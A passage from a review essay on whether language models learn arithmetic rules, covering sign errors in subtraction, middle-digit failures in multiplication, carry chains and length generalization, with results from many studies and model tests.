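The models may also work out the sign but have a strong tendency to start an answer with a digit. Jobanputra and colleagues favour a similar explanation, and both the probe results and the −b + a results are compatible with it. But a model that never worked out the sign would also fail on −b + a, and a probe might still read the sign from its activations, so neither result distinguishes between the two explanations.

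The scores a model gives each possible next token offer a simple way to separate these two explanations. If the model omits the minus sign out of habit, the minus should score higher after 3 − 5 than after 5 − 3, even if a digit scores highest both times. The minus should score about the same in both cases if the model ignores the order of the numbers. Anyone can measure these scores in an open model, but Jobanputra and colleagues report only the final answers.

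The base model may also already have the ability, and instruction tuning may bring it out. The tuned models' scores fit this explanation, but the models could instead have learned to handle negative answers during that training. One test would be to tune a base model on a few problems with small numbers and negative answers, then test it on much larger numbers. If it began to get the sign right on those too, it could probably already compare the numbers and only needed to learn when to write the minus sign. Limiting the tuned models to 20 tokens, like the base models, would show how much of their success depends on written working.

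The evidence for a habit of leaving out the sign is strongest for OLMo-2, because both OLMo-2 models got over 95% of the magnitudes right without examples but still left out most of the signs. For the other six models, the low scores without examples probably reflect the prompts as much as skill at subtraction. GPT-3's results also make it unlikely that base models in general can't learn to use the sign from examples.

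## Whether failure at multiplication shows that no rule was learned

A base model that answers 3 − 5 with 2 has the magnitude right and the sign wrong. Wrong products are usually partly right too, but the correct digits tend to be the first and the last. Those digits take the least computation, so they are weak evidence that a model can multiply.

### The ends and the middle of a product

One way to work out 348 × 62 is to add up the single-digit products in each column, plus the carry from the column on its right.

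| Column | Single-digit products | Carry in | Column total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 × 2 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Tens | 4 × 2 + 8 × 6 = 56 | 1 | 57 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 30 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Thousands | 3 × 6 = 18 | 3 | 21 | 1 |

The 2 carried out of the thousands column goes in front, giving 21,576.

The last digit, 6, follows from 8 × 2 alone. The first follows from the rough size of the answer, because 350 × 60 = 21,000. The middle digits have no such shortcut. The 5 in the hundreds column depends on five of the six single-digit products and on the carries from two columns, and a mistake in any of them can change it. A model that could only round numbers and multiply last digits might answer 21,436, which has three of the five digits right and is within 1% of the correct answer.

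In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) calculated how much knowing particular digits of the operands reduces the uncertainty about each digit of their product. The operands' last digits determine the product's last digit, and their first digits remove 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. But each pair removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty about the product digit next to that one. When both operands have four digits, no single operand digit or pair of them removes as much as 1% of the uncertainty about the product's four middle digits. As these figures would suggest, GPT-4 and ChatGPT got the first and last digits right much more often than the whole answer.

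### A forecast from 2023

In tests that Dziri and colleagues ran in early 2023, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew to five digits.

The researchers represented each problem as a computation graph, a diagram with a node for every value in the school procedure and an arrow from each value to those calculated from it. For 7 × 49, multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a written 3 and a carried 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 makes 34, and putting 34 before the 3 gives 343. The length of the longest chain of arrows shows how many steps must be done in sequence. Researchers can also use the graph to check a model's written working step by step.

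To see whether the models just needed more training, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a single task) on problems drawn from a set of about 1.8 million products, up to three by three and four by two digits. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on held-out problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions gave the same result, as did 60 passes through the training problems, which cost $50,000. Barman and colleagues later found that accuracy in addition collapsed similarly just beyond the longest numbers in training. The way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens was probably not the only obstacle, because a GPT-2-XL trained from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million products of up to four by four digits, failed even on three-digit numbers.

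Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of computation graphs from their training data, without learning the procedure that joins the fragments. Their main evidence is that the fragments in a model's working appeared in the training data more often when its final answer was right. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the training data contained only correct working, so a step with a mistake in it could never match anything there. Wrong answers would tend to have fewer matches even if the model followed the full procedure with occasional mistakes.

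Products of four-digit and two-digit numbers provide better evidence. The training data for written working did not include problems of this size. In 82.3% of the problems with a correct final answer, the working contained at least one mistake, so the model must often have reached the answer some other way. The researchers suspect that it had memorized many of these products, though ordinary text is unlikely to contain more than a small share of the 810,000 possible ones.

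They also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on large problems. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, and mistakes rarely cancel out, a calculation with n steps is right with probability about (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so they argued that transformers could be inherently limited on tasks with many steps.

The limit depends on ε, so the formula alone doesn't determine it. GPT-4's 59% on problems with nine single-digit products corresponds to an error rate of about 6% per product. At that rate it would almost never multiply two 20-digit numbers correctly, which requires 400 single-digit products. A model that made one error per 10,000 products would succeed 96% of the time. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that a model checks its working and corrects mistakes.

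The forecast has not held up well for models that can write out their working, since the strongest one in Mohsenvand's test got almost every long sum and product right. Answering without written working is harder, though models have improved at that too. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the answer alone and found that it got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, whereas GPT-3 got most two-digit products wrong. GPT-5.2's first mistake was on 127 × 82, where it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414, getting only the middle digit wrong.

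Many models still fail to multiply long numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models on the same problems as text, pictures and sound. It measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two operands by the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy was often close to zero above 100, the score for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so the errors came from the calculation. Accuracy would fall this way if the models made mistakes at a steady rate per step, but also if they had no procedure for the middle digits, because longer numbers require more steps and produce more middle digits.

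Balter and colleagues also tried to find out which method two Qwen models tend to use, by measuring the probability the models assigned to short descriptions of three methods. The description of splitting a number into parts, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36, had the highest probability. This shows which of the three descriptions the models are most likely to write, but they may calculate in some other way.

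### What ordinary training fails to find

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares small transformers that learned to multiply two four-digit numbers with others that did not. Each had two layers with four attention heads each, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and wrote the units digit first. The training set had 80,800 problems, about one in a thousand of the 81 million possible.

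With ordinary training on questions and answers, a network got 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the products. If the mistakes had fallen at random among the eight digits, about 19% of the products would have been right (0.81⁸). Instead, almost every answer had a mistake in the middle. The network soon learned the first digit and the last two, then the hundreds digit, but never mastered the other four. A network with 12 layers did no better.

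Researchers first trained another network on worked solutions, such as 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. After each pass through the data, they removed a few tokens of the working, until only the question and answer remained. By then the network got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

It seems to do this by storing partial products and retrieving them later. While the network reads the problem, each head in the first layer combines one digit from each operand and stores the result at the current token's position. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the pairs for that column from those positions. In 348 × 62, the hundreds digit would need the pairs 3 and 2, and 4 and 6, as well as pairs from the lower columns for the carry.

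In the successful network, changing a single digit in the operands affected the answer digits it should, whereas in the ordinary network some changes that should have affected the middle digits did not. Linear probes also recovered the column totals much more accurately from the successful network than from the ordinary one. But Bai and colleagues did not change a stored product to see whether the answer changed to match, so the evidence that the network stores and retrieves products is indirect.

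They then repaired ordinary training without using any written working. They added a penalty that required the network to make each column total, including the carry, readable from two attention heads in the second layer. For 348 × 62, these totals are 16, 57, 35 and 21. Training now reduced the sum

ordinary loss + λ × average squared error in the column totals

where the ordinary loss measures how badly the network predicts the answer, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This network reached 99%.

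All three networks had the same structure and two of them succeeded, so the ordinary network's failure can't mean that such a network is unable to represent the procedure. Ordinary training settled on a worse solution. However, the successful networks learned from intermediate results that the researchers had worked out, while the ordinary network had only the answers. The experiment also covers numbers of just one length, so it doesn't show that the successful networks had a rule for five-digit numbers.

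Ordinary training can do better in other conditions. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95% as a sign that size doesn't help, but 95% is far above the failed network's 1%. GPT-3 also became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes that Dziri's team trained it on. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) describes earlier work that raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by combining techniques such as reversing the answer's digits and starting with shorter problems. The failed network could not reach the solution from that particular training set, at that size.

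### Why networks learn the ends first

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, tracked how small transformers learned to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The transformers learned the answer's outer digits first and worked inward. On sums of four numbers, they learned the highest digit first and the units last. Neither order changed when the transformers were trained to write the answer's digits in reverse.

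The school procedure starts from the units in both cases. According to Zhao and colleagues, training instead begins with whatever correlations are easiest to find. In a sum of random numbers, knowing the last digit of one number doesn't help predict the last digit of the total, because 7 plus an unknown digit can end in any digit. The first digit of the total, however, can be partly predicted from the first digit of one of the numbers.

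In multiplication, a single digit of one operand can partly predict the first or last digit of the product. For example, multiples of a whole number ending in 5 always end in 0 or 5, and multiples of an even number are always even. Dziri and colleagues calculate that one operand's last digit removes 22% of the uncertainty about the product's last digit, and that its first digit removes about 20% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. They found no useful clue for three of the four digits that Bai's ordinary network failed to learn.

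To test whether later learning depends on earlier learning, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of every total in their addition problems with a random one. The network then learned none of the lower digits, and its error rate on them stayed near 90%, the rate for guessing. It also failed to learn them from correct totals when training ignored its mistakes on the thousands digit. The network evidently needed to learn the thousands digit before the others, although in the school procedure the thousands digit depends on the lower ones.

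An unusual order of learning doesn't show that the finished network lacks a rule. Bai's network with the penalty on column totals also learned the ends first and the middle last, and it still reached 99%.

### How much a better layout supplies

Wei argues that the links between distant digits, usually blamed for making multiplication hard, are a "mirage" created by writing the problem as a single line and processing it all at once. When multiplication is done on paper, each step involves only a few neighbouring figures.

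To demonstrate this, Wei used binary numbers on a grid. Each cell holds one digit of the first number multiplied by one digit of the second. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the grid looks like this:

| | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each diagonal from lower left to upper right contains the products for one column of the answer. The diagonals' totals are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Carrying in binary gives 100011, which is 35.

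A small network repeats one step on this grid. Values move diagonally towards the edge, where they add up, and every two ones in a total become a carry to the next row. Each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours. The network has 321 parameters and learned the step in 15 seconds from numbers with two to six binary digits. It then got every tested product right, including 50 with operands of 4,096 binary digits, about 683 times as long as the longest in training.

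Much of the procedure was in place before the network started. An ordinary program had calculated every partial product, nearly 17 million for the largest problems, and lined up those that belong together. The program also repeated the step until nothing changed and rounded each cell to a whole number, so small errors couldn't build up. Each cell came with a signal for whether its value was odd or even, which is most of what carrying in binary requires. In training, the network received correct examples of single steps, so it never had to work out the procedure from finished products. It still had to learn to move the values and pass on the carries, but that is a small part of multiplication.

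The layout alone wasn't enough for a network to handle longer numbers. Wei gave the same grid and the same training steps to five other networks, including three transformers. All five learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention spreading differently over a larger grid, so that a step learned on small grids no longer works.

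The grid result is compatible with Bai's. Wei accepts that the long-range links are real for a network that reads a line of digits and answers at once, as Bai's did. Both studies imply that multiplication has a simple procedure that a network can carry out under suitable conditions. A model's failure is therefore evidence about the model, its training and the format of the problem together. None of the experiments suggests that the rule is too complicated for a small network.

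### Mistakes that keep the right parity

A general language model has no grid and no penalty on column totals, but its mistakes can still give some indication of how it calculates. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, including every pair of one- or two-digit numbers and random samples of longer ones, up to three by four digits. The models had to answer directly, in at most ten tokens. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong tens digits that had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even).

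| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of those wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit. Wrong digits picked at random would match in parity only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one. For example, 348 × 62 is 21,576. If the model got the tens digit wrong, one would expect an answer like 21,556 much more often than one like 21,566.

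The same comparison is less impressive for the units digit, where 89.8% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits had the right parity but the chance level is 79.1%. The chance level is this high because both the correct digits and the model's digits are mostly even. A product is odd only if both operands are odd, so three quarters of all products are even, and the correct digit was even in 84.7% of the cases the model got wrong. Suppose a model ended 90% of its answers with an even digit, using all five even digits equally often. When it missed a correct digit of 4, it would still write an even digit 88% of the time (0.72/0.82). When it missed an odd digit, it would write another odd digit only 8% of the time. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 76%, close to the 79.1% that Bolton and colleagues calculated from the model's actual outputs. Tens digits have no such skew, since they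 are even in only 54% of products.

The parity of the tens digit has a shortcut, because it depends only on the remainders of the two operands after division by 20. In 348 × 62 these are 8 and 2. Their product is 16, whose tens digit is odd, like the 7 in 21,576. There are only 400 pairs of such remainders, whereas the exact tens digit can depend on any of 10,000 pairs of two-digit endings. A model could therefore learn the parity as a pattern without learning to work out the digit. This explanation is less convincing for the hundreds digit, whose parity depends on 40,000 pairs of remainders. When both operands had three digits, 91% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity.

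Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents parity more reliably than the exact digit. Bai's network that had learned to do its written steps internally shows how this could happen. It arranged the even digits in one pentagon and the odd digits in another, so noise could move a digit around its own pentagon without changing its parity. Bolton and colleagues did not check Qwen3.5-2B's internal representations for a similar arrangement.

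The effect is absent in Llama and Gemma. Tokenization doesn't fully explain why, because Gemma splits numbers into single digits, as Qwen does, and putting spaces between the digits made no difference for Llama. Both models were much less accurate than the Qwen models, so their mistakes may have been closer to guesses. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation either, since Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than Qwen3.5-2B but showed a much weaker effect.

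The researchers also tested whether a noisy carry signal, which others had proposed as the source of addition errors, could explain the multiplication errors. On two-digit products, it predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates less accurately than a flat average did. Products without carries were easier, so carries do matter. They are also much larger than in addition, and in 99 × 99 the carry out of the tens column is 17. In the two highest columns of the longest products, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, which looks more like a carrying error, but these columns supplied few cases.

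### What multiplication can show that addition cannot

A model that looks only one column ahead for carries would get about 86% of random four-digit sums completely right. Shortcuts do much worse on products. A model that always got the first two and last two digits of an eight-digit product right, but guessed the middle four, would get one product in 10,000 completely right. A high score on random products of that size, unlike one on random sums, is therefore strong evidence that a model combines partial products and carries in a general way, at least up to that length.

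Failure at multiplication is weaker evidence that no rule was learned than failure at addition, because multiplication gives a model with a sound procedure many more chances to slip. The pattern of mistakes can help to distinguish a slip from a missing rule. GPT-5.2 got thousands of products right before giving 10,314 for 10,414, and a single digit off by one looks like a slip. Bai's ordinary network got the middle digits wrong in nearly every product, and measurements of its internals confirm that it lacked some of the necessary links. Qwen3.5-2B fits neither pattern, because it often had the parity of a middle digit right but not the digit itself. Mistakes in addition are harder to classify, because a wrong carry usually changes a digit by one whether the model slipped or used a shortcut that checked too few digits ahead.

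## Whether the rule holds for longer numbers and longer carries

Multiplication needs a more complicated procedure than addition, but the column rule that adds two-digit numbers also adds forty-digit ones by repeating the same steps. Researchers therefore often check whether a model has learned the rule by training it on short numbers and testing it on longer ones. A model that uses the rule needs no new arithmetic for longer numbers, but one that relies on stored answers, or on heuristics for certain ranges of numbers, should fail outside those ranges.

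On paper, the digits that belong together are lined up in columns, but a transformer reads a single line of tokens and also has to work out from their positions which digits to pair. Longer numbers put digits in positions the model has never had to use, and they move the plus sign, the equals sign and the answer. A model that fails on longer numbers may not have learned the rule, or it may have learned it but be unable to find the right digits. The collapse that Barman and colleagues found just beyond the training lengths fits both explanations.

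### A model that has seen every column

To find out what goes wrong first, Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Every sum had the same layout, as in 49+07=056. A single column of addition has only 200 cases: ten possible digits on top, ten below, and a carry coming in or not. The two-digit sums include all 200, so the model has already seen every column step in a three-digit sum.

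The model got 92% of the two-digit sums right. Shintani then wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero in each number, as in 049+007=0056, and accuracy fell to 0.08%. The model had learned a separate label for each position in the line, and the third position, which had always held the plus sign, now held the last digit of the first number. The model was not fully reliable even on sums it had trained on, but that can't explain such a large drop.

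Getting the model to add three-digit numbers took four repairs, each aimed at a different obstacle. The table gives one measure for each.

| Obstacle | What Shintani measured | Without the repair | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | two-digit sums written with an extra zero | 0.08% | 44% |
| Hundreds digit used as a carry flag | top two digits of the answer, in sums like 0561 | 0.1% | 69% |
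| Upper and lower digits not joined correctly | whole answer, same kind of sum | 31% | 54% |
| Wrong tens digit | whole answer, for sums of 1,000 or more | 66% | 82% |

Changing how the model represents positions did not help with the layout problem. Four alternatives, including one that gave digits in the same column the same label, all scored 0.06% or less. Only training on both layouts helped, but it lowered accuracy in the original layout from 92% to 59%. The model trained this way still got all real three-digit sums, such as 241 + 320, wrong.

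The next obstacle came from the training sums. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer had always been 0 or 1, depending only on whether there was a carry. In larger sums, the model still treated this digit as a carry and tended to give the carry value instead of the correct digit. More training on familiar problems did not change this, but the same amount of training focused on the hundreds digit did. The model then usually got the top two digits right in sums without a carry into the hundreds, but it got only about 3% of these sums entirely right because the lower digits were now wrong.

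Practice on the lower digits alone raised accuracy on whole answers to 40%, and practice on them together with the correct upper digits raised it to 54%. In a slightly larger model with the same training, when an answer had the correct upper digits but was still wrong, the only mistake was in the tens digit 95% to 97% of the time. That digit tended to be too low when no carry went into the hundreds and too high when one did. On the hardest sums, practice aimed at this error beat the control in nine of ten paired runs.

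The final scores do not measure length generalization, because the later repairs trained the model on the kind of problem being tested. It can't learn that the hundreds digit goes above 1 without practising on larger sums. The study is more useful as a diagnosis, because it found several separate faults behind one accuracy figure near zero. The carry flag may also matter well beyond this tiny model. When a model trains on numbers of up to 30 digits, the 31st digit of the answer is only ever a carried 1, so the model could make the same error at 31 digits.

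Shintani also tested a simple program that records what each column did in the training sums and builds new answers from those records. With a random fifth of the two-digit sums held out, the program got all of them right, since the remaining sums still contained all 200 column cases. It got none right on a split where every held-out sum needed a pair of units digits missing from training, or on one where every held-out sum needed a missing combination of tens digits and a carry. Treating 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same case raised these scores to 85% and 70%. On a split built around carry chains, the program scored zero with or without this change.

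Given all 200 cases, this program would add numbers of any length, because it is built to line up the columns and pass the carries along. It is therefore not the kind of shortcut that "pattern matching" suggests. A network has to learn both steps, and random held-out sums of the same length as the training sums barely test whether it has.

### How rarely long carries occur

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 45 always produce a carry and 45 never do. The other ten add up to exactly 9 and produce a carry only if they receive one. A column that receives a carry therefore produces one whenever its digits total at least 9, but the incoming carry is needed only when they total exactly 9.

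When a sum has a run of columns that each total 9, a model must use digits far to the right before it can write the first digit. Such runs are rare in random sums. The table gives the probability that a sum of two random numbers contains at least one.

| Digits in each number | Run of 2 or more | Run of 3 or more | Run of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.006% |
| 100 | 60% | 8% | 0.09% |
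| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 59% | 0.9% |

Long numbers and long carries need separate tests, because random long numbers rarely produce long carries. Fewer than one in a hundred random thousand-digit sums has a carry that passes through five consecutive columns whose digits add up to nine. In the ten-digit sum 4,444,444,444 + 5,555,555,556 = 10,000,000,000, the carry passes through nine such columns, so this sum tests long carries better than almost any of the random thousand-digit sums.

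*The Confidence Shortcut* varies the length of the carry chain while keeping the length of the numbers fixed. It tests masked diffusion models, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order and normally fill in the highest-confidence digits first. One model did badly on long chains in this order but recovered when it had to start from the units. It could calculate each column correctly, and the errors came from the order in which it filled in the digits.

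Carries can also matter more than length during training. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers to halve even numbers and to turn each odd number n into 3n + 1, using different bases. In base 6, the carry out of each digit depends only on that digit, so no chain can form. In base 8, the carry out of a 2 or a 5 also depends on the carry into it. Numbers are longer in base 6 (200,000 has seven digits in base 6 and six in base 8), so base 6 should be harder if length matters more, and base 8 if carries do. The models needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez had predicted from the carries. They needed about 2,000 each in bases 12 and 24, which also rule out chains, so carries are not the only influence.

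Longer carries aren't always harder, however. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports at least 96.8% accuracy on sums whose carry crosses every digit, but at most 73.8% on sums that only appear to contain a long carry.

### Looking one column ahead, or estimating the carry

Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models look only one column ahead for a carry. To test this, they gave Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B five sets of 100 three-digit sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The models had trouble with the first digit only in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9. One of these sets had a carry from the units (246 + 155 = 401) and the other did not (256 + 142 = 398).

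A model that guesses the undecided carries should get the first digit of random sums right about 95% of the time, not 97.4% as the researchers predicted. Always guessing "no carry" would raise this only to 95.5%. Gemma's 97.1% without examples is close to the researchers' prediction, but it is too high for guessing. Gemma must have got at least 71% of the undecided cases right, so it was using some information from the units column. Mistral scored 94.6% without examples, which fits pure guessing, but 97.5% after one solved example.

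*The Shape of Addition*, by Wen, Zhu and colleagues, offers an explanation for such partial success. It proposes that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential Φ, and then rounds down. For any column,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, as in the answer, 651.

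On this account, mistakes happen because the model's estimate is noisy. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a normal variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.05, a potential of 1.51 is about ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number and practically never goes wrong. In 164 + 373 + 159 = 696, the potential for the hundreds column is 1.96. An upward error of 0.04 is enough to turn the carry into 2 and the answer into 796, and this would happen 21% of the time.

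The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Its error rate peaked where Φ was close to a whole number and was lowest halfway between whole numbers. The formula explained 80% of the variation in off-by-one errors, with the noise σ at about 0.05. The noise grew to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for five. At the answer position they studied most closely, 657 of 705 wrong digits (93%) were off by one, compared with the roughly one-fifth expected if wrong digits were random.

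The researchers also pushed the model's activations towards a higher or lower carry. They describe four examples. In two, the model had got the digit wrong, and the potentials were 1.96 and 2.00. In the other two, the digit was correct, and the potentials were 1.62 and 2.36. Smaller pushes were enough to change the wrong digits than the correct ones. The theory predicts this result, though four examples are not many.

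A model that looked one column ahead would use only the first term of Φ, so it would have to guess the carry in both 148 + 251 and 141 + 251. With σ = 0.05, the noise account predicts a wrong carry 42% of the time in the first sum, where Φ is 0.99, but only 5% in the second, where Φ is 0.92. The results for Qwen3-4B favour the noise account. In a sum of three numbers, the carry into a column can be as large as 2, so a model using only the next column would have to guess whenever that column totals 8. But if the column after it totals only 2, Φ is at most 0.85, where the fitted curve gives almost no errors. Mistral and Gemma are older models and may work differently.

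Noise of this size limits carry chains almost as severely as a one-column lookahead does. When two numbers are added, Φ is within 0.01 of a whole number after two columns that each total 9, and the chance of a wrong carry is at least 42%. A model that works this way uses an approximate method rather than the column rule. More training may remove the limit. Wen and colleagues found the same peaks of error in one of Quirke and colleagues' small addition models that had not finished learning. In the finished model, the activations for different digits were more clearly separated.

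### Training models to handle longer numbers

By 2024, researchers had trained transformers that could add numbers longer than any they had seen in training, but not reliably. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues reached 2.5 times the training length with the right combination of number format and position labels. The results depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training problems. According to McLeish and colleagues, some of these models were nearly perfect on 100-digit sums while others scored 0% on 90-digit ones.

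The models had the same structure and learned from the same kind of problems, so neither the structure nor the kind of problem determined whether a model would handle longer numbers. Several procedures fit the short sums, and which one a network learns depends partly on chance. A finding that one network has learned a rule may therefore not hold for another network trained the same way.

McLeish and colleagues gave all digits in a column the same position label. To prepare the model for new positions, they started the labels from a random point between 1 and 100 during training. A twenty-digit number could then have labels up to 119, so the model practised using labels that it would later need for much longer numbers. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the best models got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right, and some could handle 120 digits. The large gain from better labels suggests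 that finding the right digits had been a major obstacle for earlier models.

Shintani found no benefit from a simplified scheme with shared column labels, but trained the model on numbers of only one length. McLeish trained models on 20 million sums covering every combination of lengths up to 20 digits. Column labels may help only if the training numbers also vary in length.

Another approach is a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, so that longer numbers can receive more steps. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) trained such networks on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, with 32 random seeds for each method. Networks that did equally well on the training lengths differed widely on longer numbers. The best method, in which the network learned when to stop looping, averaged 45%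 on numbers of 20 to 60 digits, counting a sum as right if any number of loops gave the correct answer. The score was 39% when the network itself determined the number of loops.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports an even quicker decline. After training on numbers of one to eight digits, its best network predicted 68% of the answer's tokens correctly for nine-digit numbers, compared with 59% for a standard transformer. At 32 digits, every model predicted only about 15% to 17% correctly, even though it was given the correct earlier digits before each prediction.

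Networks that read one symbol at a time have handled the longest numbers. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained a small network to work on a grid by reading a cell, writing a symbol and moving to a neighbouring cell. It learned from recordings of the school procedure that included each symbol and movement but not the procedure's internal state, such as whether it was holding a carry. After training on 250 recordings of decimal addition with numbers of at most three digits, the network could add 5,000-digit numbers. After training on 10,000 recordings of multiplication with at most five digits, its multiplication worked up to 1,000 digits. These were the largest sizes tested. Papazov and colleagues report that transformers reach only two to seven times their training length, even with the best formats and labels.

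The researchers' test required every step to be correct, on random numbers and on every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit. An earlier network, the Neural GPU, had done well on random binary sums but failed on repeated digits. None of the repeated-digit pairs, however, sends a carry through a column that totals exactly 9. In 444 + 555 every column totals 9, but no carry starts. The researchers also turned the trained networks into explicit tables of states and actions and proved that the tables follow the school procedure exactly, which covers this case. Proving the same for the networks themselves requires some further assumptions, which the researchers checked by experiment.

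Much as in Wei's multiplication grid, the network avoids the problem of new positions because it reads one cell at a time, so a longer number adds steps but no new kind of input. It also learns from the recordings where to go next. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) obtained exact results at any length in a similar way, with a transformer that finds the innermost brackets of an expression and evaluates those first. It handles logical formulas and modular arithmetic, but the researchers did not try column addition. These networks show that training can produce a rule that works at every length when the surrounding system finds the right symbols, but not that a model trained on ordinary text finds such a rule by itself.

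### What a rare error in a long sum means

The leading commercial models can write out intermediate steps, so they don't have to work out every carry in advance. Mohsenvand tested them in October 2026 on 100 sums and 120 products, with 20 problems of each length and one attempt per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of the 220 right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every sum of up to 100 digits right and every product, up to 20 digits by 20 digits. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 20 on the longest problems, with two open models for comparison.

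| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Eight of Gemini's eleven failures at 1,000 digits were replies that ran out of tokens, so its score of 9 out of 20 there is weak evidence that its arithmetic broke down. Across the whole test it gave only four completed wrong answers, the same number as Claude. Most of DeepSeek's failures on the longest sums were also unfinished replies. By contrast, 46 of Gemma 4 31B's 64 errors were completed wrong answers, including all 15 of its errors on the longest products.

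GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors in sums totaling 28,800 columns, or one for every 9,600 columns. A model that guessed its carries would make far more. A thousand-digit sum has about 100 columns that total 9, and a model that looked only one column ahead would have to guess the carry correctly in nearly all of them. These scores are strong evidence that the leading models, when they can write out their steps, follow a procedure that still works at lengths far beyond those at which a shortcut would fail.

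The perfect scores on products are not conclusive, because a model that got one in seven of the longest products wrong would still have an almost 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20. Random sums are also a poor test of long carries, since even a thousand-digit sum rarely has five consecutive columns that each total 9. Mohsenvand's theorem on finite tests implies that no number of correct sums could prove a model right at every length if it takes its own earlier steps as input.

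A sound procedure with a small chance of a slip at each step would produce rare errors. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested this on what it calls close carries, which occur in about a fifth of columns. It chose sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and compared the models' errors with a process that flips a weighted coin at each one. Some models fitted this process well, so an error at one close carry did little to predict an error at the next. Under such a process, a model that slips at one in a hundred close carries would get 86% of these sums right but only 13% of thousand-digit sums, which contain about 200 close carries. Accuracy would fall because the longer sums give the model more chances to slip, even though they require no new skill.

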